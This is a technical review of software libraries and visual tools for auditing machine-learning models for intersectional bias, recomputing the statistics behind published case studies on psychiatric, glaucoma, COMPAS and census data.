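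The tutorial shows rates without counts or intervals. But each rate must be a whole number of patients divided by another, and the totals must match the overall results, so the counts can be worked out:

| Patients with an affective disorder | Labelled as having schizophrenia | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 7 of 25 | 28% | 14–48% |
| Hispanic women | 4 of 37 | 11% | 4–25% |
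| Black women | 6 of 78 | 8% | 4–16% |
| Asian men | 2 of 26 | 8% | 2–24% |
| White men | 4 of 74 | 5% | 2–13% |
| White women | 4 of 107 | 4% | 1–9% |
| Asian women | 0 of 33 | 0% | 0–10% |
| Hispanic men | 0 of 32 | 0% | 0–11% |

Black men's rate is 5.2 times white men's. The ratio is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 16, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.005, which is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for comparing all seven other groups with white men. The remaining differences are too small to interpret with this much data. Checking by race alone would have given a rate of 13% for all Black patients, 2.9 times the white rate, and hidden how much better the model did on Black women than on Black men.

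Wang and colleagues then remove race from the model's inputs and retrain it. The ratio for Black men rises to 6.9, which they describe as a further increase in the disparity. The retrained model still mislabels 7 of the 25 Black men. The ratio rose because it now mislabels 3 white men instead of 4. Removing race did not help Black men, but a difference of one patient is no evidence that it made the disparity worse.

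The intervals in the table use the Wilson formula, which works for small groups and rates of zero. Fairlearn's bootstrap would give the Hispanic men an interval of 0 to 0, the same fault as in the Stanford audit. Fairlearn also calculates intervals for the largest gap between groups, but these are biased upward because the extreme groups are picked. Its developers warn that overlapping intervals do not show that two groups are equal.

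Fairlearn can also split the data by a control feature, such as an applicant's income band, and report the gaps within each band. This makes the groups even smaller, and the developers caution that past discrimination may have affected income as well.

### AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) has two interfaces. In the older one, users define the privileged and unprivileged groups by hand, for example older men against everyone else, and get one comparison at a time. The newer one follows the conventions of the machine-learning library scikit-learn and has a function that applies any measure to every combination of the attributes. In the AIF360 documentation's example, which uses the German Credit data, the share of people with good credit is 74% for older men, 70% for older women, 61% for young men and 55% for young women. The function doesn't report counts or intervals,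 so users have to calculate them separately.

A related function compares each group with everyone else. It treats the group as the privileged one, so the signs are easy to misread. The AIF360 example gives young women a value of +0.165, which means everyone else is 16.5 percentage points more likely than young women to have good credit.

AIF360 can also calculate smoothed differential fairness, by default adding 0.5 to the count of each outcome. For the earlier pair of groups, whose $\varepsilon$ was 0.89 or 2.92 depending on the smoothing constant, the default gives 1.44. An audit that reports $\varepsilon$ should therefore state the constant used.

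Of the five libraries, only AIF360 can search for groups the auditor has not specified in advance. It includes a version of Zhang and Neill's bias scan and an audit based on the work of Kearns and colleagues. By default, the scan looks only for groups whose risk the model overestimates, so finding groups whose risk it underestimates takes a second run. The default penalty for complicated groups is $10^{-17}$, effectively zero, so the scan may return a long and odd description. The AIF360 page for the scan describes no significance test, so the auditor has to check separately whether the result for the worst group could be due to chance.

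Aequitas works from a similar table of outcomes, scores and attributes, but analyses each attribute separately. Its demonstration on 7,214 COMPAS defendants lists six racial groups, two sexes and three age bands, but no combinations of them. To audit combinations, a user can add a column that joins the attributes, with values such as "Black woman", and Aequitas will treat that column as another attribute. The user chooses a reference group for each attribute, or lets the library pick the largest group or the one with the lowest metric value.

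Aequitas can mark differences as statistically significant, but at least two of the marks in its demonstration are wrong. The false positive rate is 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, a gap of about 13 standard errors, yet Aequitas marks it as not significant. It marks the difference between women (32.1%) and men (32.4%) as significant, although that gap is only a fifth of a standard error. The demonstration used an early version of the library, and later releases may have fixed the problem, but an auditor should recalculate the significance of any difference that matters.

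### How meval tests each group

meval is a toolbox from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Medicine, designed mainly for medical images. It takes a table of predictions, true outcomes and any other recorded details, including technical ones such as the type of scanner, and one command produces an interactive report. The auditor sets a minimum group size and the largest number of attributes to combine, and meval tests every group that qualifies.

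In the psychiatric data, race and sex define 14 groups, including broad ones such as all women. Comparing every pair would take 91 tests. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group with the people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it, which takes 14 tests. For example, they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This also avoids comparing young women with all women, a group that includes them. In the psychiatric data, meval would compare the 25 Black men with the 177 women who are not Black. The model mislabels 8 of these women (4.5%).

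The test itself is a permutation test that works for any measure:

1. Calculate the difference between the two groups and divide it by its standard error.
2. Shuffle people between the two groups, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculate.
3. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

Dividing by the standard error matters because groups often differ in size and base rate. Without it, the test could find a performance gap between groups that differ only in other ways. meval then applies the Holm correction across all the groups. For Black men, an exact test of 7 in 25 against 8 in 177 gives a p-value of about 0.0006, well below 0.0036, the strictest Holm threshold for 14 groups. With 200 groups, the strictest threshold would be 0.00025, so each test would need at least about 4,000 shuffles. That is slow for measures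 whose standard error has no formula, because meval must estimate it by bootstrapping within every shuffle.

This choice of comparison group can hide intersectional gaps. One example is the model that selects every man of race A, every woman of race B and nobody else. The test compares women of race A with men of race B, who differ from them on both attributes, and shows no gap because the model rejects everyone in both groups. It also shows none between the two groups that the model selects, or between the races or sexes overall. With two yes-or-no attributes, the interaction always cancels out of this comparison, leaving only the attributes' separate effects. Because meval uses the size of the gap and its p-value to choose which groups to display, these four groups would also rank low in its charts. An auditor can catch the problem by reading the full table of rates or by using AIF360's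 comparison with everyone else, which would show a selection rate of 0% for women of race A against 67% for the rest.

meval always reports confidence intervals. It uses the Wilson formula for rates and a special method for AUROCs in groups of 50 or fewer, where the standard formula is unreliable. It also offers measures meant to be less sensitive to group size and base rate. One is precision gain, which rescales precision by the base rate $\pi$:

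$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{\text{precision} - \pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{precision}}$$

In the earlier example, precision was 47% in one group and 89% in the other only because their base rates differed. Precision gain is 0.875 in both. Recall gain, the matching measure for sensitivity, changes with the base rate (0.97 in the first group and 0.75 in the second), so the area under a curve that combines the two measures still depends partly on the base rate.

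### FairLogue and the glaucoma model

FairLogue, a toolkit for clinical models, has three components. The first trains a model on the user's data and compares selection and error rates across groups defined by one attribute or a combination of attributes. It can drop groups below a chosen size. As described, it suits a developer better than an outside auditor who has only a vendor's predictions.

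The second component is for models that predict an event that treatment can prevent. If a model flags a patient, doctors treat the patient and the event never happens, an ordinary audit counts a false alarm. A group that receives more treatment will then seem to have more false alarms. FairLogue instead estimates the rate at which the model flags people who would not have had the event without treatment:

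$$\text{cFPR}(a) = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{no event if untreated},\ \text{group } a)$$

The third component applies similar reasoning when there is no treatment. It shuffles the group labels to estimate how much error rates would differ between groups if membership were random, then compares the observed gaps with that estimate. The resulting "u-value" works in the opposite direction from a p-value, so a value near zero means that the gaps are consistent with chance.

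Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, tried the first and third components on a model that predicts whether patients will have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. The data came from All of Us, a large American health research programme that recruits groups which studies have often left out. Of 3,880 patients, 726 (18.7%) had surgery. The model, a logistic regression with 56 inputs, had an AUROC of 0.709. On the test data it performed as follows:

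| Group | People | Surgery cases found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 247 | 45% | 32% |
| White women | 238 | 78% | 28% |
| Black men | 130 | 72% | 43% |
| Black women | 170 | 66% | 39% |
| All men | 402 | 56% | 34% |
| All women | 433 | 72% | 33% |

The largest gap in selection rates among the four combinations of race and sex was 0.20, compared with 0.10 by race and 0.07 by sex. The gap in the share of surgery cases found was 0.33, compared with 0.08 by race and 0.17 by sex. The gap in false positive rates was 0.15, compared with 0.10 by race and 0.01 by sex.

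Souligne and Subbian conclude that single-attribute checks can mask compounding inequities. Those checks did hide the size of the gap, but the model missed white men most often, which is not the pattern "compounding" suggests. Black men had the most false alarms. The model found a much larger share of women's cases than men's among white patients, and a slightly smaller share among Black patients.

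The table has no confidence intervals. If 18.7% of each group had surgery, the figures for white men and white women are each based on about 45 cases, and the 33-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 19 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 17 points between the best and worst of four groups of these sizes. The gap is therefore probably real but could be much smaller than 33 points.

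The test set was meant to be a fifth of the data, or 776 people, but the table covers 835. Souligne and Subbian balanced the data by adding extra copies of patients from the rarer outcome class. If they did this before splitting off the test set, the same patient could appear in both training and test data, and the real number of cases would be smaller.

The third component gave u-values near zero, so by that analysis the gaps were consistent with chance after accounting for the patients' other characteristics. Souligne and Subbian caution that this does not prove the model is fair. When group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, u-values tend towards zero however the model behaves. The component also uses outcomes predicted by a statistical model rather than the surgeries that took place, so it can miss errors that the predictions do not capture. Whatever the cause of the gap,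 a clinic using this model would still have missed more than half of the white men in the test data who went on to have surgery.

### What the libraries cover

Souligne and Subbian say that existing libraries, including Fairlearn, AIF360 and Aequitas, "do not natively support" assessments of several demographic attributes at once. This is right for Aequitas and fair for AIF360's older interface, but wrong for AIF360's newer interface and for Fairlearn. In Fairlearn, crossing attributes takes one extra column, and the release notes for *v0.10.0*, from December 2023, already list the psychiatric tutorial. The claim is also right for the comparison tool in fairMLHealth, a library for health models. According to its documentation, fairMLHealth measures protected attributes separately and cannot yet combine them.

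Sutariya and Petersen criticize Fairlearn and AIF360 more narrowly, for lacking statistical tests and performance curves for each group. The criticism about tests is better supported, since neither library's documentation for its group comparisons describes any. The table shows what each library's documentation or paper describes.

| | Crosses attributes without extra code | Confidence intervals | Correction for many tests | Search for unknown groups | Pooling of small groups | Last release |
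|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Yes | On request (bootstrap) | No | No | No | 0.14.0, June 2026 |
| AIF360 | Yes, in the newer interface | No | No | Yes | No | 0.6.1, April 2024 |
| Aequitas | No | No | No | No | No | 1.1.0, February 2026 |
| meval | Yes | Always | Holm | No, but tests all combinations up to a chosen size | No | No numbered release; paper from December 2025 |
| FairLogue | Yes | No, for the group rates | Tests overall gaps, not each group | No | Optional, in the treatment component | No numbered release; paper from April 2026 |

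The first three release dates come from Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* as of June 2026. AIF360 has the widest range of methods, but by then it had gone more than two years without a release.

Some smaller libraries also offer intersectional checks. ShortKit-ML, from Critical Data, drops combinations below a minimum size and reports the risk as unknown if fewer than two remain. This is sensible, because an audit with too little data should not count as a pass. ValidMind, a commercial product, combines the protected attributes into one categorical variable and charts the error rates for each combination. EquiBoots, from the University of California, Los Angeles, adds bootstrap intervals and significance tests to group comparisons, but it was still an early test version in August 2026.

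None of the five main libraries offers MAIHDA or structured regression. An auditor can instead export each group's result and size from Fairlearn or meval and pool them in separate statistical software. Each size should count only the people the measure uses, such as the 25 Black men with affective disorders.

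## Visual tools for finding and comparing groups

The code libraries return their results as tables. Auditing the 32 groups in the diabetes data on six measures produces 192 numbers, and a reader could easily miss that one group does badly on several measures. A chart that plots each group's rate along a line makes the outlying groups obvious.

Plots draw attention to groups with extreme results, even when those results are due to chance. Among 32 small groups that a model serves equally well, chance alone can produce a large gap between the best and worst results. Groups can also overlap, so the same few errors may account for the points for women, older women and older Hispanic women, even though these look like three findings.

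### FairVis

Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019), in *FAIRVIS*, describe a browser-based tool for exploring a finished model's results. The user loads a table of people's characteristics, their true outcomes and the model's yes-or-no predictions, and then works with four linked panels:

- Histograms show how people are spread across each characteristic. Ticking "race" and "sex" creates every combination of the two, and ticking single values creates one group.
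- Strip plots show each group as a short line at its value on some measure, beside the overall average. The user can add a strip for each of ten measures, and pointing at a group highlights it on all of them.
- A comparison panel sets two groups side by side, with their results, base rates and characteristics.
- Cards along the bottom suggest groups to examine, or groups that resemble the selected one.

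The suggestions come from k-means clustering, which sorts people into a chosen number of clusters with similar characteristics. A cluster has no rule for membership, so FairVis describes it by what its members mostly share. For characteristic $i$ in cluster $k$, it calculates the entropy

$$S_{k,i} = -\sum_v \frac{N_{k,v}}{N_k}\ln\frac{N_{k,v}}{N_k}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of people in the cluster and $N_{k,v}$ the number with value $v$. The entropy is zero if everyone has the same value. If 99% of a cluster are men, the entropy of sex is 0.06, and if half are men it is 0.69. Each card lists the characteristics with the lowest entropy first, and the user can sort the cards by any measure. The clustering ignores the model's errors, so it does not create gaps by gathering mistakes together. However, it may scatter a badly served group across several clusters.

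FairVis finds groups similar to a selected cluster by comparing the distribution of every characteristic in the cluster and each other group, then adding up the differences. For a user-defined group, it changes one or two of the defining values and looks for the largest changes in performance. If accuracy drops when only marital status changes, marital status probably matters, but if accuracy barely changes, the problem may affect a broader group.

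In one worked example, an imaginary data scientist splits the COMPAS defendants by race and sex. Accuracy ranges from about 50% to 100% across the groups. COMPAS is right about roughly two thirds of defendants overall, so the group with 100% accuracy almost certainly contains only a few people. At that overall rate, it would be right about both members of a two-person group more than 40% of the time. Black men are at the far end of the strip for false positives, with a rate of 43% against an average of about 29%. The comparison panel shows that almost 60% of Black men were rearrested, compared with just over 40% of white men, so the user can see that base rates may explain part of the gap in false positives.

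The data scientist then sorts the suggested clusters by false positive rate and finds one of 249 people, mostly white women charged with a felony, with a rate of 39%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the group may have been too small to get priority in training, or the model too simple. Chance could also explain the high rate. About 137 of these people were not rearrested, so the rate has a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Tested alone, the difference from 29% has a p-value of about 0.01, but it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten groups. Such a correction matters here because the data scientist found this cluster by working down a sorted list.

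The other example is a model that predicts whether people earn less than $50,000 a year. It is almost 10 points more accurate for women than for men, although its precision and recall are higher for men. The model is about 71% accurate on a suggested cluster made up mainly of wives, compared with 85% overall. Searching for similar groups turns up 44 married women whom the census recorded as someone's child in the household. The model does worst on them, but an accuracy near 80% in a group that small has a margin of error of about 12 points.

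A slider lets users hide groups below a chosen size. Cabrera and colleagues describe no confidence intervals or correction for the number of groups, and report no user study. *FairCompass* (2023) has similar panels for exploring groups and adds a guide to choosing a fairness definition.

### Visual Auditor

Slice-finding algorithms can return a list of more than a hundred badly served groups. *Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) charts the output of one such algorithm, Slice Finder, inside a computational notebook, where many data scientists already work.

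Each group appears as a circle, and groups defined by similar characteristics sit near each other. Darker circles have a higher log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, and larger circles represent more people. Circle size follows a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 100 to 1,000 people looks the same as one from 1,000 to 10,000. Another layout draws lines between groups that share many members, with thicker lines for greater overlap. This helps users notice when several findings come from the same set of errors. Users can also set a minimum group size, show only the worst few groups, or switch to the groups on which the model does unusually well.

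The tool combines at most two characteristics to keep the groups easy to interpret. It could show Hispanic women, women over 80 and Hispanic people over 80, but not Hispanic women over 80. The chart also has no uncertainty intervals, although the circle sizes give some indication of which groups are small.

Four data scientists and engineers from Fiddler AI, a company that sells software for monitoring models, each spent an hour with the tool. They found it easy to use, and one said large, dark circles caught the eye immediately. Several of the tool's developers worked at Fiddler AI, so the participants were judging their colleagues' work. The study recorded their opinions but did not check whether the groups they picked out were badly served.

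### DiscriLens

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning*, built DiscriLens to show the conditions under which a model treats one protected group differently. A college may admit 50% of men and 42% of women, yet admit equal shares of both among applicants with the same major and test score. DiscriLens looks for the gaps that remain after this kind of comparison:

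1. A causal search suggests "resolving" attributes, such as test score, that can justify different decisions. The user can change the list, and removes attributes such as postcode that may stand in for race.
2. A rule-mining algorithm finds combinations of characteristics that predict the model's decisions.
3. For each combination $s$ that includes all the resolving attributes, the program calculates the risk difference

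$$RD = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=1, s) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, s)$$

where $\hat Y=1$ is the favourable decision and $A=1$ marks the protected group. It keeps the combinations whose difference, in either direction, exceeds a threshold.

A scatter plot shows these combinations by size and risk difference, and a table has one row per combination and one column per characteristic. Beside the table, circles filled with dots represent the people. People who belong to two overlapping combinations appear in a separate circle, which avoids the tangled outlines of an ordinary Euler diagram.

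DiscriLens has no significance test, and the threshold in the main example was 25 percentage points. If a combination covers ten boys and ten girls, and the model gives each of them a 50% chance of a favourable prediction, the gap between the boys' and girls' rates will exceed 25 points by chance about a quarter of the time. The results also depend on the resolving attributes. When a teacher in one trial removed two of them, including days absent, discrimination appeared in data that had shown none. He warned that two analysts "might draw opposite conclusions."

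DiscriLens handles only one protected attribute at a time. It can find that a model disadvantages women among people with a particular job or level of education, but an auditor checking for discrimination against Black women has to define them as the protected group in advance.

Sixteen engineering postgraduates with machine-learning experience answered questions about two datasets, using DiscriLens for one and an Euler diagram with a searchable table for the other. They were faster with DiscriLens and more accurate on nearly every task. This is reasonable evidence that people can read the display, but the study did not ask participants to judge whether the gaps it showed were real.

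### Divisi

The newer *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) handles datasets with too many characteristics to search exhaustively. By default, it picks 100 records at random and considers only groups that contain at least one of them. It starts from single characteristics, keeps the highest-scoring groups, and adds conditions up to a limit of three. It also drops any group with less than 1% of the records, which would be fewer than 50 patients in the diabetes test set.

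Users can switch a condition on or off and see how a group's error rate changes. A map places similar records close together, with coloured borders showing which groups each belongs to.

Divisi searches for groups in one part of the data and calculates the displayed results on another. This removes much of the exaggeration that comes from picking extreme groups. Some of the exaggeration returns when users reorder the list, because the new ranking uses the displayed results.

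One ranking, called "interaction effect", divides a group's error rate by the highest rate among the broader groups that contain it. A score above 1 means that every condition defining the group raises the rate, which can happen without any interaction. If error rates are 10% for white men, 20% for white women, 30% for Black men and 40% for Black women, the effects of sex and race add without interacting. With equal group sizes, the highest rate among the broader groups is 35%, for all Black people, so Black women score 40/35, or 1.14.

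Thirteen data scientists used Divisi to find out which airline passengers were dissatisfied and where a model made mistakes. Several were surprised that delays, which they had expected to matter most, rarely appeared in the results. Nine used the map, and six of those used it to discard groups that covered the same passengers. Five wondered whether some patterns were due to chance, and Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that Divisi does not help users assess this.

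### What auditors ask for

*Functional Requirements for Interactive Bias-Audit Tools*, a two-page poster by Lenders and Calders (2023), lists requirements drawn from earlier interview studies with practitioners and other potential auditors. The requirements cover the predictions, the input data and the practicality of auditing many groups. The table checks each tool, as described in its paper, against the requirements that matter most for intersectional groups.

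| | FairVis | Visual Auditor | DiscriLens | Divisi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines protected attributes | Any number | Up to two | One, within conditions on other attributes | Up to three by default |
| Shows group sizes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows confidence intervals | No | No | No | No |
| Relates similar or overlapping groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
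| People in the user study | None | 4 | 16 | 13 |

All four tools help users find groups, but none helps them judge how precise a group's result is. Lenders and Calders want intervals so that auditors can focus on systematic problems instead of mistakes due to chance. Their list does not include a correction for the number of groups or a comparison with the sum of separate disadvantages.

All four are research tools. Visual Auditor and Divisi came out as Python packages in 2022 and 2025, respectively, but research software often stops working as the libraries it relies on change. An auditor should check for recent releases before planning an audit around any of the four.

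### What people conclude from the charts

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without technical training can use a visual fairness tool. Their dashboard, FairAware, evaluates a system that suggests job vacancies. It combines four fairness measures into one score, displays the three groups with the lowest scores, and lets users define groups by two attributes at once. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers used it on 10,000 invented candidates, whose records the researchers had designed to contain common biases.

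Each participant chose an attribute and named the group that fared worst on it. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right. Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). The other 14 were wrong, though only four of them named the wrong group. Participants who spent longer on the task did better. Scores on a test of how the measures work did not predict success on the task, and the median score was only 43% even after participants had used the dashboard. People who already knew about fairness measures felt they understood the tool better, but did hardly any better on the test.

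The dashboard therefore helped many people find the lowest score without understanding what it meant. The measures can confuse experts too. Verheyden and colleagues define the impact ratio so that a value below 0.8 suggests discrimination, which would make a high ratio a sign of fairness, but they later describe users who read it that way as mistaken.

In *Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues taught business students the impact ratio using text with simple images, a static chart, or an interactive chart whose numbers students could change. Among the 382 students analysed, scores on recall questions rose about 13 percentage points more with either chart than with text, but neither chart improved answers to harder questions about the concept. Only 16 of the 122 students with the interactive chart changed any numbers.

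*Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (Tupakula and Shamsuddin, 2025) reports a small pilot that asked people whether two clouds of coloured dots looked different. Their answers depended partly on the wording of the question, so judging a chart by eye is a poor substitute for a statistical test.

None of these studies asked people to distinguish a real intersectional gap from one produced by chance. In FairAware the biases were built in, and participants looked for them one attribute at a time. An intersectional audit is harder because its smallest groups often have the most extreme results.

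### A chart suited to small groups

Plotting each group's result against its size would show that difficulty. Curves on the chart can mark the range of results that chance would produce for each group size if the model treated everyone equally, corrected for the number of groups. With 32 groups and a model that is right 80% of the time, a group of 25 would fall below the lower curve only if the model made 12 or fewer correct decisions (48%), and even 25 correct decisions would not put it above the upper curve. The lower limit would be about 66% for a group of 100 and 76% for a group of 1,000.

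Each point also needs an interval and the number of people used to calculate the measure, such as the number of true cases for a false negative rate. In FairAware's pilot, users overlooked warnings about small groups, so Verheyden and colleagues replaced those groups' results with the label "not enough data". This prevents misreadings but hides groups for which the model may perform badly. Showing the results with wide intervals would keep these groups visible, but this is unsuitable when a group is so small that publishing its result would reveal someone's diagnosis.

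Sorting groups by their raw results puts the noisiest ones at the top. Sorting by the smallest gap the data support, using bounds that hold for all groups at once, is safer. An interactive tool could also count the groups a user has looked at, because every new combination is another comparison.

Dividing people more finely makes groups easier to describe but harder to compare. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced a similar trade-off in *Who Defines "Best"?* when they built a chart for comparing language models on different kinds of prompt. Splitting the prompts into more clusters gave more specific topics but wider intervals, so they chose 400 clusters as a compromise.

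A second mark for each group could show the result predicted by adding the separate disadvantages. In the simulated psychiatric data, adding the effects of race and sex predicts a false positive rate of 9.4% for Black men, which is below the whole interval around their actual rate of 28%. This gap does not establish an interaction, because the prediction is based on only 14 errors in the other three groups and is uncertain too. The estimated interaction is about 19 points, with a margin of error of about 20, so the chart should also draw an interval around the prediction.
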